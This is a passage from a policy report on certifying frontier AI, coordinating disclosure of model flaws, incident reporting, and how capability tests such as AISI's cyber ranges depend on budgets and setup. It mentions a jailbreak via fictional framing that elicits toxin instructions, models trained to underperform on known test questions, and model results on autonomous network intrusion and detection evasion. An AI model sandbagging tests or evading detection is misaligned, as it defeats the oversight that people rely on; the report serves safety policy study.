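Both Patel and Janovsky et al. put the cost of a Common Criteria evaluation at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the time at months to years. Industry sources give more favorable figures. The laboratory CCLab advertises a *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*. A 2020 presentation on ENISA's website put the cost at well under €1 per unit sold and the added time at about one month if the evaluation is conducted alongside development.

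These figures may describe different customers. Patel sorts failed and delayed evaluations into nine types and traces seven to the developer's decisions, often made long before the laboratory became involved. For example, a security target might list twelve encryption options when the product supports nine, because someone copied the text from an older version. A developer who prepares well can avoid most of these failures and delays.

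ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certifying a cryptographic module costs $200,000 or more and takes 18 to 30 months. Vendors have spent much of this time waiting for government reviewers. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process, reports that the government's part took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. The programme had started accepting modules under the new standard in 2022 and had validated only 19 of them.

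The government had too few reviewers for the reports it received. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) estimates that about 15 people ran the whole programme, while 23 laboratories sent them reports. A typical validation at the lowest security level took about a year, but testing took only two to four months of that. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent 250 of its 341 days in the process waiting for review.

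Licensing more laboratories would have produced more reports for the same 15 people to read. Any plan to use private auditors whose assessments officials must approve risks the same problem.

The programme tried to reduce the queue in 2024 by issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* acknowledges that these offered less assurance because the review was less rigorous. Lawlor said they had not shortened the wait much. By then the programme planned to give some modules, such as software at the lowest security level, a faster, narrower review, and to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

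On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* named 174 modules. Only 12 were waiting for a reviewer, four of them since 2025, and most of the rest were under review or going back and forth between reviewers and laboratories. The total in process, including unnamed modules, had fallen from 236 in September 2025 to 182. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still in a round of comments six months later.

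Software can change a lot during government review. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that in February 2026, version 1.0.0 of a cryptographic module for the Go programming language was still under review, while version 1.26.0 already had its certificate for the underlying algorithms.

NIST hopes automation will help. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that identifies which requirements apply to a module, checks that the laboratory has supplied evidence for each one, and can issue a certificate. The project started with software at the lowest security level, and a human must still review some of the evidence. In an April 2026 draft, Celi and colleagues wrote that innovation was outpacing the capacity of vendors, laboratories and validators. Automation is easiest where a test has a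 fixed right answer, as it does for an encryption algorithm, and fewer tests of frontier models have one.

### Whether certified products have fewer flaws

The best data on this come from Janovsky and colleagues, who collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched the products to the main US database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability in each of 362 products, which is a lower bound because the database is incomplete and their matching was cautious. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. Evaluators can't be expected to find all of these, but buyers should know that more flaws may be found after a product is certified.

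The researchers then tested whether stricter evaluation went with fewer or milder flaws, using a rank correlation, in which 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Assurance level had effectively no correlation with the number of flaws (−0.02) and a correlation of −0.28 with their average severity. Among individual requirements, configuration management (tracking exactly what is in each version) and vulnerability analysis had the strongest correlations with severity, at −0.35 and −0.34 respectively.

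Stricter evaluation might therefore prevent some of the worst flaws without much reducing the total number. But products evaluated at higher levels also differ in type and purpose, which could explain some of the correlation. The researchers also left out smart cards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. Chips and smart cards account for about a third of all certificates, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, and they are stable, narrow products that should suit this kind of evaluation best.

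The study compared certified products only with each other, not with similar uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification reduces flaws. The researchers found that the common types of weakness, such as buffer overflows, were similar to those in open-source projects. *Chain of trust* (2024) suggests that vendors may develop products more strictly and add safeguards to meet certification requirements. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much difference it makes.

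### Applying the method to a frontier model

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can search the web and run code, with a filter that blocks questions about weapons. To certify it under the same method, someone would first have to write a protection profile. A requirement for a firewall can list the permitted protocols, and an evaluator can check each one. Patel points out that no such list exists for a machine-learning component, because its behaviour is learned, and that it is unclear what to require even of a simple classifier.

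A capability evaluation is even harder to turn into a requirement. Testers might find that a model completes 40% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. To turn that result into a pass or fail, someone has to choose a limit, which means deciding how much risk to accept. The testers would also have to show that they had brought out the model's full ability, because otherwise a weak testing laboratory would pass more models than a good one.

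Certification suits safeguards better, because the Common Criteria's way of rating attackers could carry over. For example, a filter might be required to withstand attacks by five specialists for two weeks using publicly available tools. If it passed, buyers and regulators would know how hard someone had tried to defeat it, which they usually can't tell from a developer's statement that it has tested its safeguards. Passing would not prove that the filter is secure, since another specialist might still defeat it quickly.

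The scheme must also define the product. A certificate for the weights alone will not cover the filter, the tools or any monitoring, while a certificate for the whole service will cover parts that the developer changes all the time. A narrow definition would let a developer exclude the code tool, as the camera's evaluation excluded hostile networks, and get a certificate for a chatbot that customers use as an agent. Hosted models also share a problem that Patel describes for cloud software in general, which is that the vendor runs the only copy, and so the customer has no configuration to check.

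Other companies will build products on the certified model and inherit its faults. When Janovsky and colleagues traced the ROCA flaw, they linked 16 certificates directly to it and found another 119 that referred to those 16. An AI scheme would need to record which products depend on which model, in a form that a computer can search. The Common Criteria had no such record, so researchers had to reconstruct the links from thousands of PDFs.

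Strictly speaking, a certificate for one exact version lapses as soon as the developer changes anything. When a security patch comes out, owners of certified devices already have to choose between running an uncertified version with the patch and a certified version with a known flaw. This problem would be much worse for AI, because a developer that learns of a new way around its filter should fix the filter that day, and a scheme that discouraged quick fixes would make models less safe.

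The Common Criteria has a procedure called assurance continuity for carrying a certificate over to an updated product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the EUCC's rules on assurance continuity and on certifying a series of related products. An AI scheme could sort changes in advance by how much retesting they require. New weights or a powerful new tool might require a full evaluation, while a change to the filter might require only a quick repeat of the safeguard tests. But small changes can alter a model unpredictably, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how much needs retesting. Patel considers two alternatives for software that changes continuously: certifying the process that produces each version and checking samples, or certifying a small, stable core. Neither is ready for use, and either would make a certificate mean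 less than it does now.

Some findings would go out of date even if the developer changed nothing, because better elicitation can reveal a capability that the testers missed. A certificate for a frontier model would therefore need a short validity period and a list of changes that end it early.

### What certification could cover

The security of model weights is the most obvious candidate for certification. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Protecting them is mostly ordinary information security, such as controlling who can log in, encrypting stored files and limiting how much data can leave a server. Assessors can write requirements for all of this and check whether they are met. Some of the components already go through validation. NIST's November list, for example, includes the hardware that protects encryption keys in Amazon's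 cloud. The assessment would have to assume a much stronger attacker than a typical US product evaluation does, because hostile governments are likely to want the weights. It would also have to cover employees with legitimate access.

Certification could also cover a developer's management processes, including how it records versions, who can approve a release, and how quickly it handles reported flaws. Blancco's certificate includes a process requirement for fixing flaws. Configuration management, the requirement most closely associated with milder flaws in the study by Janovsky and colleagues, would transfer to AI with few changes. Under the European Commission's January 2026 proposal, EU certification could cover an organisation's cybersecurity as well as its products, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*. A process certificate would provide little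 evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous, and a regulator should not accept it as a substitute for testing the model.

Good version records would also help the regulator check whether the released model is the one the testers examined. Patel recommends that certified devices include a command that lets the owner check whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. A developer could do something similar for a hosted model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights and reporting the current fingerprint through its API. The regulator would still need occasional access to the servers, since a dishonest developer could report a false fingerprint.

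Organisations that receive early access to models could also be certified. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the executive order on frontier models provides for "trusted partners" but sets no public criteria for choosing them. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria, in consultation with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Existing security assessments are well suited to checking whether a company can store a dangerous model securely.

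Governments could also accredit the people who test models. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme and the EU's national accreditation bodies already do this for security laboratories, and NIST lets a laboratory seek accreditation for some kinds of product and not others. AI testers could likewise qualify separately in cybersecurity and biology. The accreditor would need its own AI experts to judge whether a laboratory is good at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities. It could give each laboratory an openly available model whose abilities other experts had already measured, and see how many of those abilities the laboratory could elicit. Laboratories would have to retake this test often, because elicitation methods change quickly.

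### The case for building a market of evaluators

Defenders of certification can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that governments should start certifying, because certification creates a profession. The Common Criteria has given laboratories in many countries a shared vocabulary and method. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the company has completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, and that 52 of the evaluated products also appear on the US government's list. Governments that wanted to test AI models in 2023 had no comparable supply of trained people.

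Recognizing test results across borders would be valuable for AI too. Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. In the same article, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. Under the Common Criteria, countries accept each other's results without agreeing on a single evaluator. This would be harder with AI tests that rely on classified information.

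The shared methods also make preparation easier. Under the US scheme the test activities are public, so a developer can run them before paying a laboratory. Public tests would work well for the security of weights, because preparing for them improves security, but they would work badly for capabilities, because a developer could train a model to do poorly on known questions while the dangerous ability remains. Hassabis wants secret tests for a related reason, though these are harder for outsiders to check or for other countries to recognise.

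Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products under Common Criteria. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives laboratories an incentive to certify products that ought to fail. ARI's plan to route fees through a government fund would reduce that incentive, and so would having the government assign the laboratory.

The market may also be too small. Common Criteria laboratories serve a large number of vendors, many of whom need a certificate to sell to governments. The handful of frontier developers could easily afford the fees but might not provide enough steady work for several competing laboratories. Certifying the security of weights and accrediting testers would widen the market, because cloud providers, companies that adapt models and government contractors could all use the same services. Governments could start now by requiring the certificates in their AI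 contracts, as the United States already does for cryptographic modules.

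## What security coordination and incident reporting show

Security agencies also deal with flaws and attacks that come to light after certification. They help people who find a flaw reach someone who can fix it before criminals use it, and they collect reports of attacks so they can warn others. A body for frontier AI would have to do both.

### One software flaw, from discovery to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a security flaw privately to the company, then publishes it after an agreed time. For example, a researcher might find that anyone who sends an overlong file name to a popular file-sharing program can read other customers' files. Publishing this at once would let attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, but the company may do nothing if the researcher tells no one else.

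CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the parties involved. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases for decades. The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it too, the vendor makes the product, deployers run it, and a coordinator helps when the others can't manage alone. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder writes a report that lets someone else reproduce the flaw, and sends it to the vendor.
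2. If the vendor doesn't answer or disputes the report, or if many vendors have the same flaw, the finder can turn to a coordinator, who checks the report and contacts the vendors.
3. The coordinator sets a publication date. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* gives 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, unless the coordinator and the reporter agree on another date.
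4. The vendor writes and tests a fix. Where possible, companies that build the program into their own products receive it privately before publication.
5. The vendor or the coordinator assigns a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A hospital, a maker of scanning tools and a government agency can then be sure they are discussing the same flaw.
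6. The vendor, the coordinator and often the finder publish advisories, and deployers install the fix.

CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period starts when it first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay publication by staying silent. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert the companies that depend on the product, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. CERT/CC has no legal power over vendors, but its credible promise to publish gives them a good reason to cooperate. A technical institute for AI with a protected right to publish could encourage cooperation in the same way.

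However, CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of the flaw and as the embargo gets longer, and somebody else may find it independently. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw is usually a reason to publish sooner.

The process also depends on shared infrastructure that needs funding. The US government pays MITRE, a nonprofit, to run the CVE catalogue, which grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of expiring before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended it.

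### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain fictional framing makes chatbots from three developers explain how to produce a toxin. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The chatbots' behaviour probably qualifies, because each developer forbids such answers. Much other bad behaviour doesn't qualify, such as a model giving worse advice to some groups of people with no attacker involved.

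*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a wider term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside what the designers intended the model to do. This definition works well for a narrow tool, but a general-purpose model has hardly any defined scope, and the developer, who defines that scope, could describe an embarrassing behaviour as intended. A public body could reduce this problem by publishing its own list of behaviours that always count as flaws.

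The flaw is also harder to reproduce. The overlong file name probably works every time, but a chatbot might refuse nine times and answer on the tenth. A useful report would therefore need the exact model version, the settings and the number of attempts. If the developer updates a hosted model, the finder may no longer be able to show that the flaw existed.

Spring and Householder (2021), both from CERT/CC, asked in a thought experiment what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. They considered flaws in learning algorithms as well as in individual trained models. A CVE number for a trained model would apply to that model and perhaps its close relatives, while one for a learning algorithm could apply to almost every model built with it, including future ones. Spring and Householder also noted that academic researchers know about algorithm flaws but have no clear way to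 reach the people who run the systems. A shared catalogue might help with that, even if its entries were less precise than those for software.

AI differs most from ordinary software in how flaws can be fixed. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix only part of the problem, and that they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommends that disclosures emphasise mitigations, which reduce the danger without removing the flaw. For the toxin, these might include a filter on the chatbot's answers or closer monitoring of accounts that ask about chemistry. Developers of hosted models can apply a mitigation for every customer at once, which is an advantage over ordinary software vendors.

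Publishing the flaw in the file-sharing program tells its users to install the fix. Publishing the prompt wouldn't protect the people whom the toxin might hurt in the same way, because they are mostly not the chatbot's customers and have nothing to install. If the fix is only partial, attackers could keep using the published prompt for months. A coordinator could still keep to a deadline by publishing which models are affected and how well the mitigations work, while withholding the prompt, and this would preserve most of the pressure on developers.

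Developers other than the three in the example may also be affected, and the finder may not have access to their models. A public testing body that already has access could try the prompt on all of them and tell each developer how its own model responded. CERT/CC says one-to-one communication scales badly when many parties are involved, and developers may be reluctant to tell competitors about their own weaknesses, so a central coordinator would be particularly useful.

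Security coordination has begun voluntarily. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws that can pass reports to CERT/CC. Experts at CERT/CC and in a related AI security team review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build on their models.

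A dangerous capability fits the disclosure process less well because it isn't a defect. A model that can break into well-defended networks may be doing exactly what its developer trained it to do, so there may be no patch to wait for. The people who most need a warning are the networks' defenders. CERT/CC reduces disclosure to two questions that participants keep asking: what should they do with what they know, and who else needs to know it? A testing body could ask the same questions about capabilities, but it would need contacts far beyond the AI industry to act on the answers.

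### Four reporting systems

Disclosure handles flaws, ideally before anyone exploits them, while incident reporting starts when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Four systems are useful comparisons: the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) collection of medical device reports.

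| | NIS2 | CIRCIA (proposed rule) | ASRS | FDA device reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Critical infrastructure organisations | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals |
| Duty to report | Yes | Yes, once the rule takes effect | No | Yes |
| Threshold | Severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others, whether actual or possible | A "substantial" cyber incident | Any safety concern | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again |
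| Recipient | National response team or authority | CISA | NASA | FDA |
| Publication | Reports usually stay confidential | Exempt from disclosure laws | Public database without names | Mostly public |
| Power to punish | National authorities | CISA can subpoena; the Justice Department can sue | None | FDA is also the regulator |

NIS2 splits reporting into stages because organisations know little about an incident at first. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, they send an early warning that indicates whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, they send a first assessment of severity and impact. Within a month of sending that assessment, they report the likely cause and what they have done about it. The national incident response team should respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where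 possible, and offer guidance on request.

Reporting in stages would suit AI incidents well. A developer might know within an hour that an agent has deleted a customer's records but need weeks to find out why. With only one deadline, developers would either have to guess at the cause or report too late to warn other customers. The reply to a report also matters, because people are more willing to report if they get help in return.

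NIS2 covers incidents that were capable of causing severe harm, which includes some near misses. But it is a directive, which each member state must write into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. Organisations that operate across the EU therefore had to follow old rules in some countries and new rules in others.

### CIRCIA's long wait for a rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, after a wave of ransomware attacks, because no federal agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure. The law would require organisations to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident had happened, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. This duty takes effect only once CISA has issued detailed rules. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports that CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026.

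*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the government has not released the text, so nobody outside it knows how much CISA changed in response to complaints about scope, deadlines and duplication.

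Much of the dispute concerns what counts as an incident. Jaikaran (2024), in *CIRCIA*, summarises the definition in the 2024 proposal. An incident is "substantial" if it has any of these effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's IT systems
- a serious impact on the safety or resilience of systems that control physical equipment
- disruption of the organisation's ability to do business
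- exposure of its data through a supplier, such as a cloud provider.

Jaikaran calls CISA's reporting threshold relatively low and explains that the agency chose it to help identify significant attacks and their patterns. Those reporting must still decide whether an incident is "substantial" or "serious" while they are responding to it. Khan warns that "critical safety incident", the equivalent term in AI proposals, could cause similar problems. Lawmakers could make these terms easier to apply by adding examples of events that always count.

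The proposal also exempts actions by approved security researchers. A similar exemption for tests might make sense in an AI law, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it should end as soon as a test affects an outside system.

### What the reports would cost

CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimates that the proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. CISA expected 25,507 reports in the first year, with a range of 9,681 to 57,149. The range is wide because the agency had no comparable programme to learn from. For its main estimate, it assumed that 5% of organisations would report an incident each year and half of those reports would need a supplement.

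Completing the reports would account for only $79 million of industry's costs. Organisations would spend about $1.06 billion understanding the rule, including $432 million spent by nearly 13 million businesses that would read just enough to learn that it doesn't apply to them. Most of the rest would go towards preserving records for two years.

These figures support a low reporting threshold for frontier AI. The few frontier developers would know that the law covers them, so the largest cost, that of businesses finding out whether they are covered, would almost disappear. Asking developers for twice as many reports would add little cost. Costs would rise if lawmakers extended the duty to every business that uses a frontier model, because millions of businesses would again have to check whether the law applies to them.

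The government needs enough staff to use the reports it receives. Dividing CISA's estimates by the number of reports gives about $5,700 in government spending per report, including set-up costs, compared with about $375 for the time an organisation spends filling in the form. Jaikaran reports that CISA expected to need $116 million and 70 posts in the 2025 fiscal year, before any reports were due.

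Incident reports need more than money to be useful. Jaikaran cites findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that earlier federal programmes shared information too late, didn't tailor it to recipients, and didn't give them clear steps to take. CIRCIA therefore requires CISA to turn the reports into analysis for others. An AI body should have a similar duty, with deadlines for its warnings as well as for developers' reports.

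### One recipient or several

CISA would be one of many agencies requiring reports of cyber incidents. Jaikaran counts more than 50 federal reporting requirements, on top of state laws on data breaches. One attack on a listed hospital company could require reports to CISA, the health department, the SEC and several states, each with its own deadline and form.

CIRCIA lets an organisation report once if CISA and the other agency it reports to have agreed that their requirements are similar enough. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But Jaikaran doubts that other regulators will give up their own rules, since they want the information for different reasons. The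 SEC's rule, for example, exists to inform investors.

Agencies with separate purposes can still receive incident reports through a single body. CIRCIA requires federal agencies to pass incident reports to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA plans to send information to the relevant agencies just as quickly. For an AI incident, one body could receive the report and pass the parts about a cyberattack to the security agency and those about a medical device to the health regulator. Regulators can act only on reports that reach them, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that AI reports uncover without any new AI powers.

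### Safe harbours and separate investigators

CIRCIA encourages organisations to report incidents candidly by barring regulators from basing an action on a report and by keeping reports out of evidence in court. Regulators can still act on what they learn about an incident from the press or a whistleblower. If an organisation fails to report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, its answers are not protected and can go to prosecutors and regulators, which gives organisations a clear reason to report before they are subpoenaed.

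Congress can let such protection lapse, as it did for several weeks in autumn 2025 with the separate 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that a year later associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew the law for another ten years.

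Aviation goes further by having a body separate from the regulator receive confidential reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976 and has run the system, ASRS, ever since. NASA's analysts remove names before sharing a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

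A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can compel evidence but can't fine anyone or change the rules. It recommends changes, and the FAA must respond but doesn't have to agree. Courts can't use the board's conclusions about an accident's cause in a lawsuit for damages. The board can criticise the FAA as well as airlines, which would be difficult for investigators who worked inside the FAA.

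The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received about two million reports, but nobody can use them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. A sudden rise in reports about one airport might mean more danger there or just more awareness.

Aviation's reporting system would need some changes for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of others, but a detailed report about a frontier model would probably reveal which of about five developers made it. Confidentiality could protect individual employees better than it could protect companies. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access could report the mistake to a technical institute, which would pass on the lesson without the engineer's name. The company would still have to report serious events to the regulator.

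Because experts are scarce, a government could start with a small investigation team inside the testing institute instead of creating a third body, and give the team the right to publish without the regulator's approval.

### The reports that never arrive

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. US device manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries since 1984. Two years later, the GAO estimated that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals, and found that the more serious problems were less likely to reach the agency. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report too. When the FDA later inspected 17 hospitals after infections and other injuries linked to devices, it found that some had not filed required reports.

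The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Most are public, so outside researchers can look for patterns the agency has missed. The reports are often incomplete, and a popular device will generate more of them than a rare one, which limits what researchers can learn from them. For years the FDA also let some manufacturers file summaries that it kept out of its public database, where outside researchers could not see them. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that these summaries covered more than a million incidents since 2016, and the FDA then ended the programme and released the data.

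Cyberattacks also go unreported. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group in 2022, it compared the group's list of victims with its own records and found that only about 20% had reported the attack to law enforcement. Measurements this good are rare because they require a second source that doesn't depend on the victims. CISA notes that only about 0.7% of defence contractors report incidents each year under a mandatory scheme, while data on cyber losses suggest that incidents are more common. The two sources count different things, so the gap between them is not a precise measure of how many reports are missing.

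CISA also concedes it's unsure how it would find organisations that fail to report, since it would first have to learn about the incident some other way. It based its cost estimate on 100 requests for information and five subpoenas a year, across more than 316,000 organisations. An organisation that wanted to hide an incident might reasonably expect to avoid detection.

An AI regulator would have only a few developers to watch, so it could check them much more thoroughly, but it would still need sources other than the developers themselves. Customers often notice when an agent damages their systems, cloud providers can see unusual activity on their servers, and employees may know about incidents that aren't visible outside the company. A law could protect all of them when they report and require the largest customers and cloud providers to do so. A developer deciding whether to report an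 incident would then have to consider that someone else might report it.

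## What testing experiments show about judging capability and securing systems

Testers try to find out what a model could do, beyond what incident reports show models have already done. The experiments they published in 2025 and 2026 show how much their findings depend on how they test.

### Checking a system and estimating a capability

A security assessor checks a specified system against known requirements and a described attacker. Suppose a developer wants an assessment of the servers that hold its model's weights. The assessor gets a list of the servers, a rule that nobody may copy the weights without a second person's approval, and a description of the attacker, such as a criminal group with stolen passwords and a month to work. The assessor tries to break the rule within those limits and reports whether the attempt succeeded.

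A capability tester estimates the upper limit of what a model can do, often with no agreed requirement to test against. For example, nobody has agreed which network to use, or how often a model must succeed, in a test of whether it can take over a company's network by itself. The model's success rate also depends on the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and any further training. The tester wants to know the highest rate a determined attacker could reach by varying these, but can try only a few combinations. Even a precise measurement of the best combination tried therefore gives only a lower limit for that highest rate.

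Security assessors and capability testers both have trouble showing that something is absent. A security assessor who finds no flaw may have missed one, as the laboratories that evaluated the chips with the ROCA flaw did. But the assessor can stop on reaching the limits on time and tools agreed for the attacker. A capability tester has no such stopping point, and may fail to find an ability only because the elicitation was weak.

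*Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that even developers don't know what a system can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. It argues that evaluators should state their assumptions. A tester might state, for example, that the model had no internet access, that each run ended after two days, and that nobody retrained the model. Readers could then judge which attackers the result applies to.

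Even when a developer has written down a threshold, testers have to interpret it. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Two competent testers could disagree about what makes a target hardened. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Ruling out a level requires showing that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one.

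### A cyber range with no planted way in

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved to ranges because its earlier hacking puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly represented defensive monitoring. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a weak route.

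AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI planted no route, so a model had to find one. AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

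| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an infrastructure fault cut off GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on its first use.

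The successes prove that the models have the ability under these conditions, but the conditions favored them. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a capability evaluation requires, so the results don't describe the public versions.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as attackers with a foothold inside. The starting point can affect results a lot. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a similar test by Booz Allen, a US government contractor. Four models took full control of the network, but only Claude Mythos could do it without a stolen employee credential. AISI will therefore test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

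Finally, the range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection in a real company. Another tester's results suggest that models are weaker at this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all of the firm's short network attack and software exploitation challenges, but in only 52% of those on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

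Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI saw the same model defeat a hardened network every time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But a regulator that relied only on Irregular's report would have formed a different impression of the model than one that relied only on AISI's.

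GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the Astra models' successes. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### How budget, tools and training change the score

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure how much work it does on a task. For years, capping tokens had little effect on test results because models tended to get stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that this changed around November 2025. Newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally gave them. AISI allowed each attempt 50 million tokens, and Irregular, which ran its own tasks in parallel, allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

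The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about five percentage points per doubling, so the next five points would require 100 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million would report that the model nearly always fails.

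AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why token caps affect the most worrying tasks first. Models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a cap cuts off long tasks while short ones still get a full attempt. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time. These were tasks of about two hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

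The cap also makes progress look slower than it is. Across the past year's models, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A government that tested each new model with the same small budget would underestimate how quickly the danger was growing, even though its measurements were consistent.

These findings come partly from a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI data on two cyber benchmarks. Each model made five separate attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer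 had been saved. Models could keep submitting answers in both conditions.

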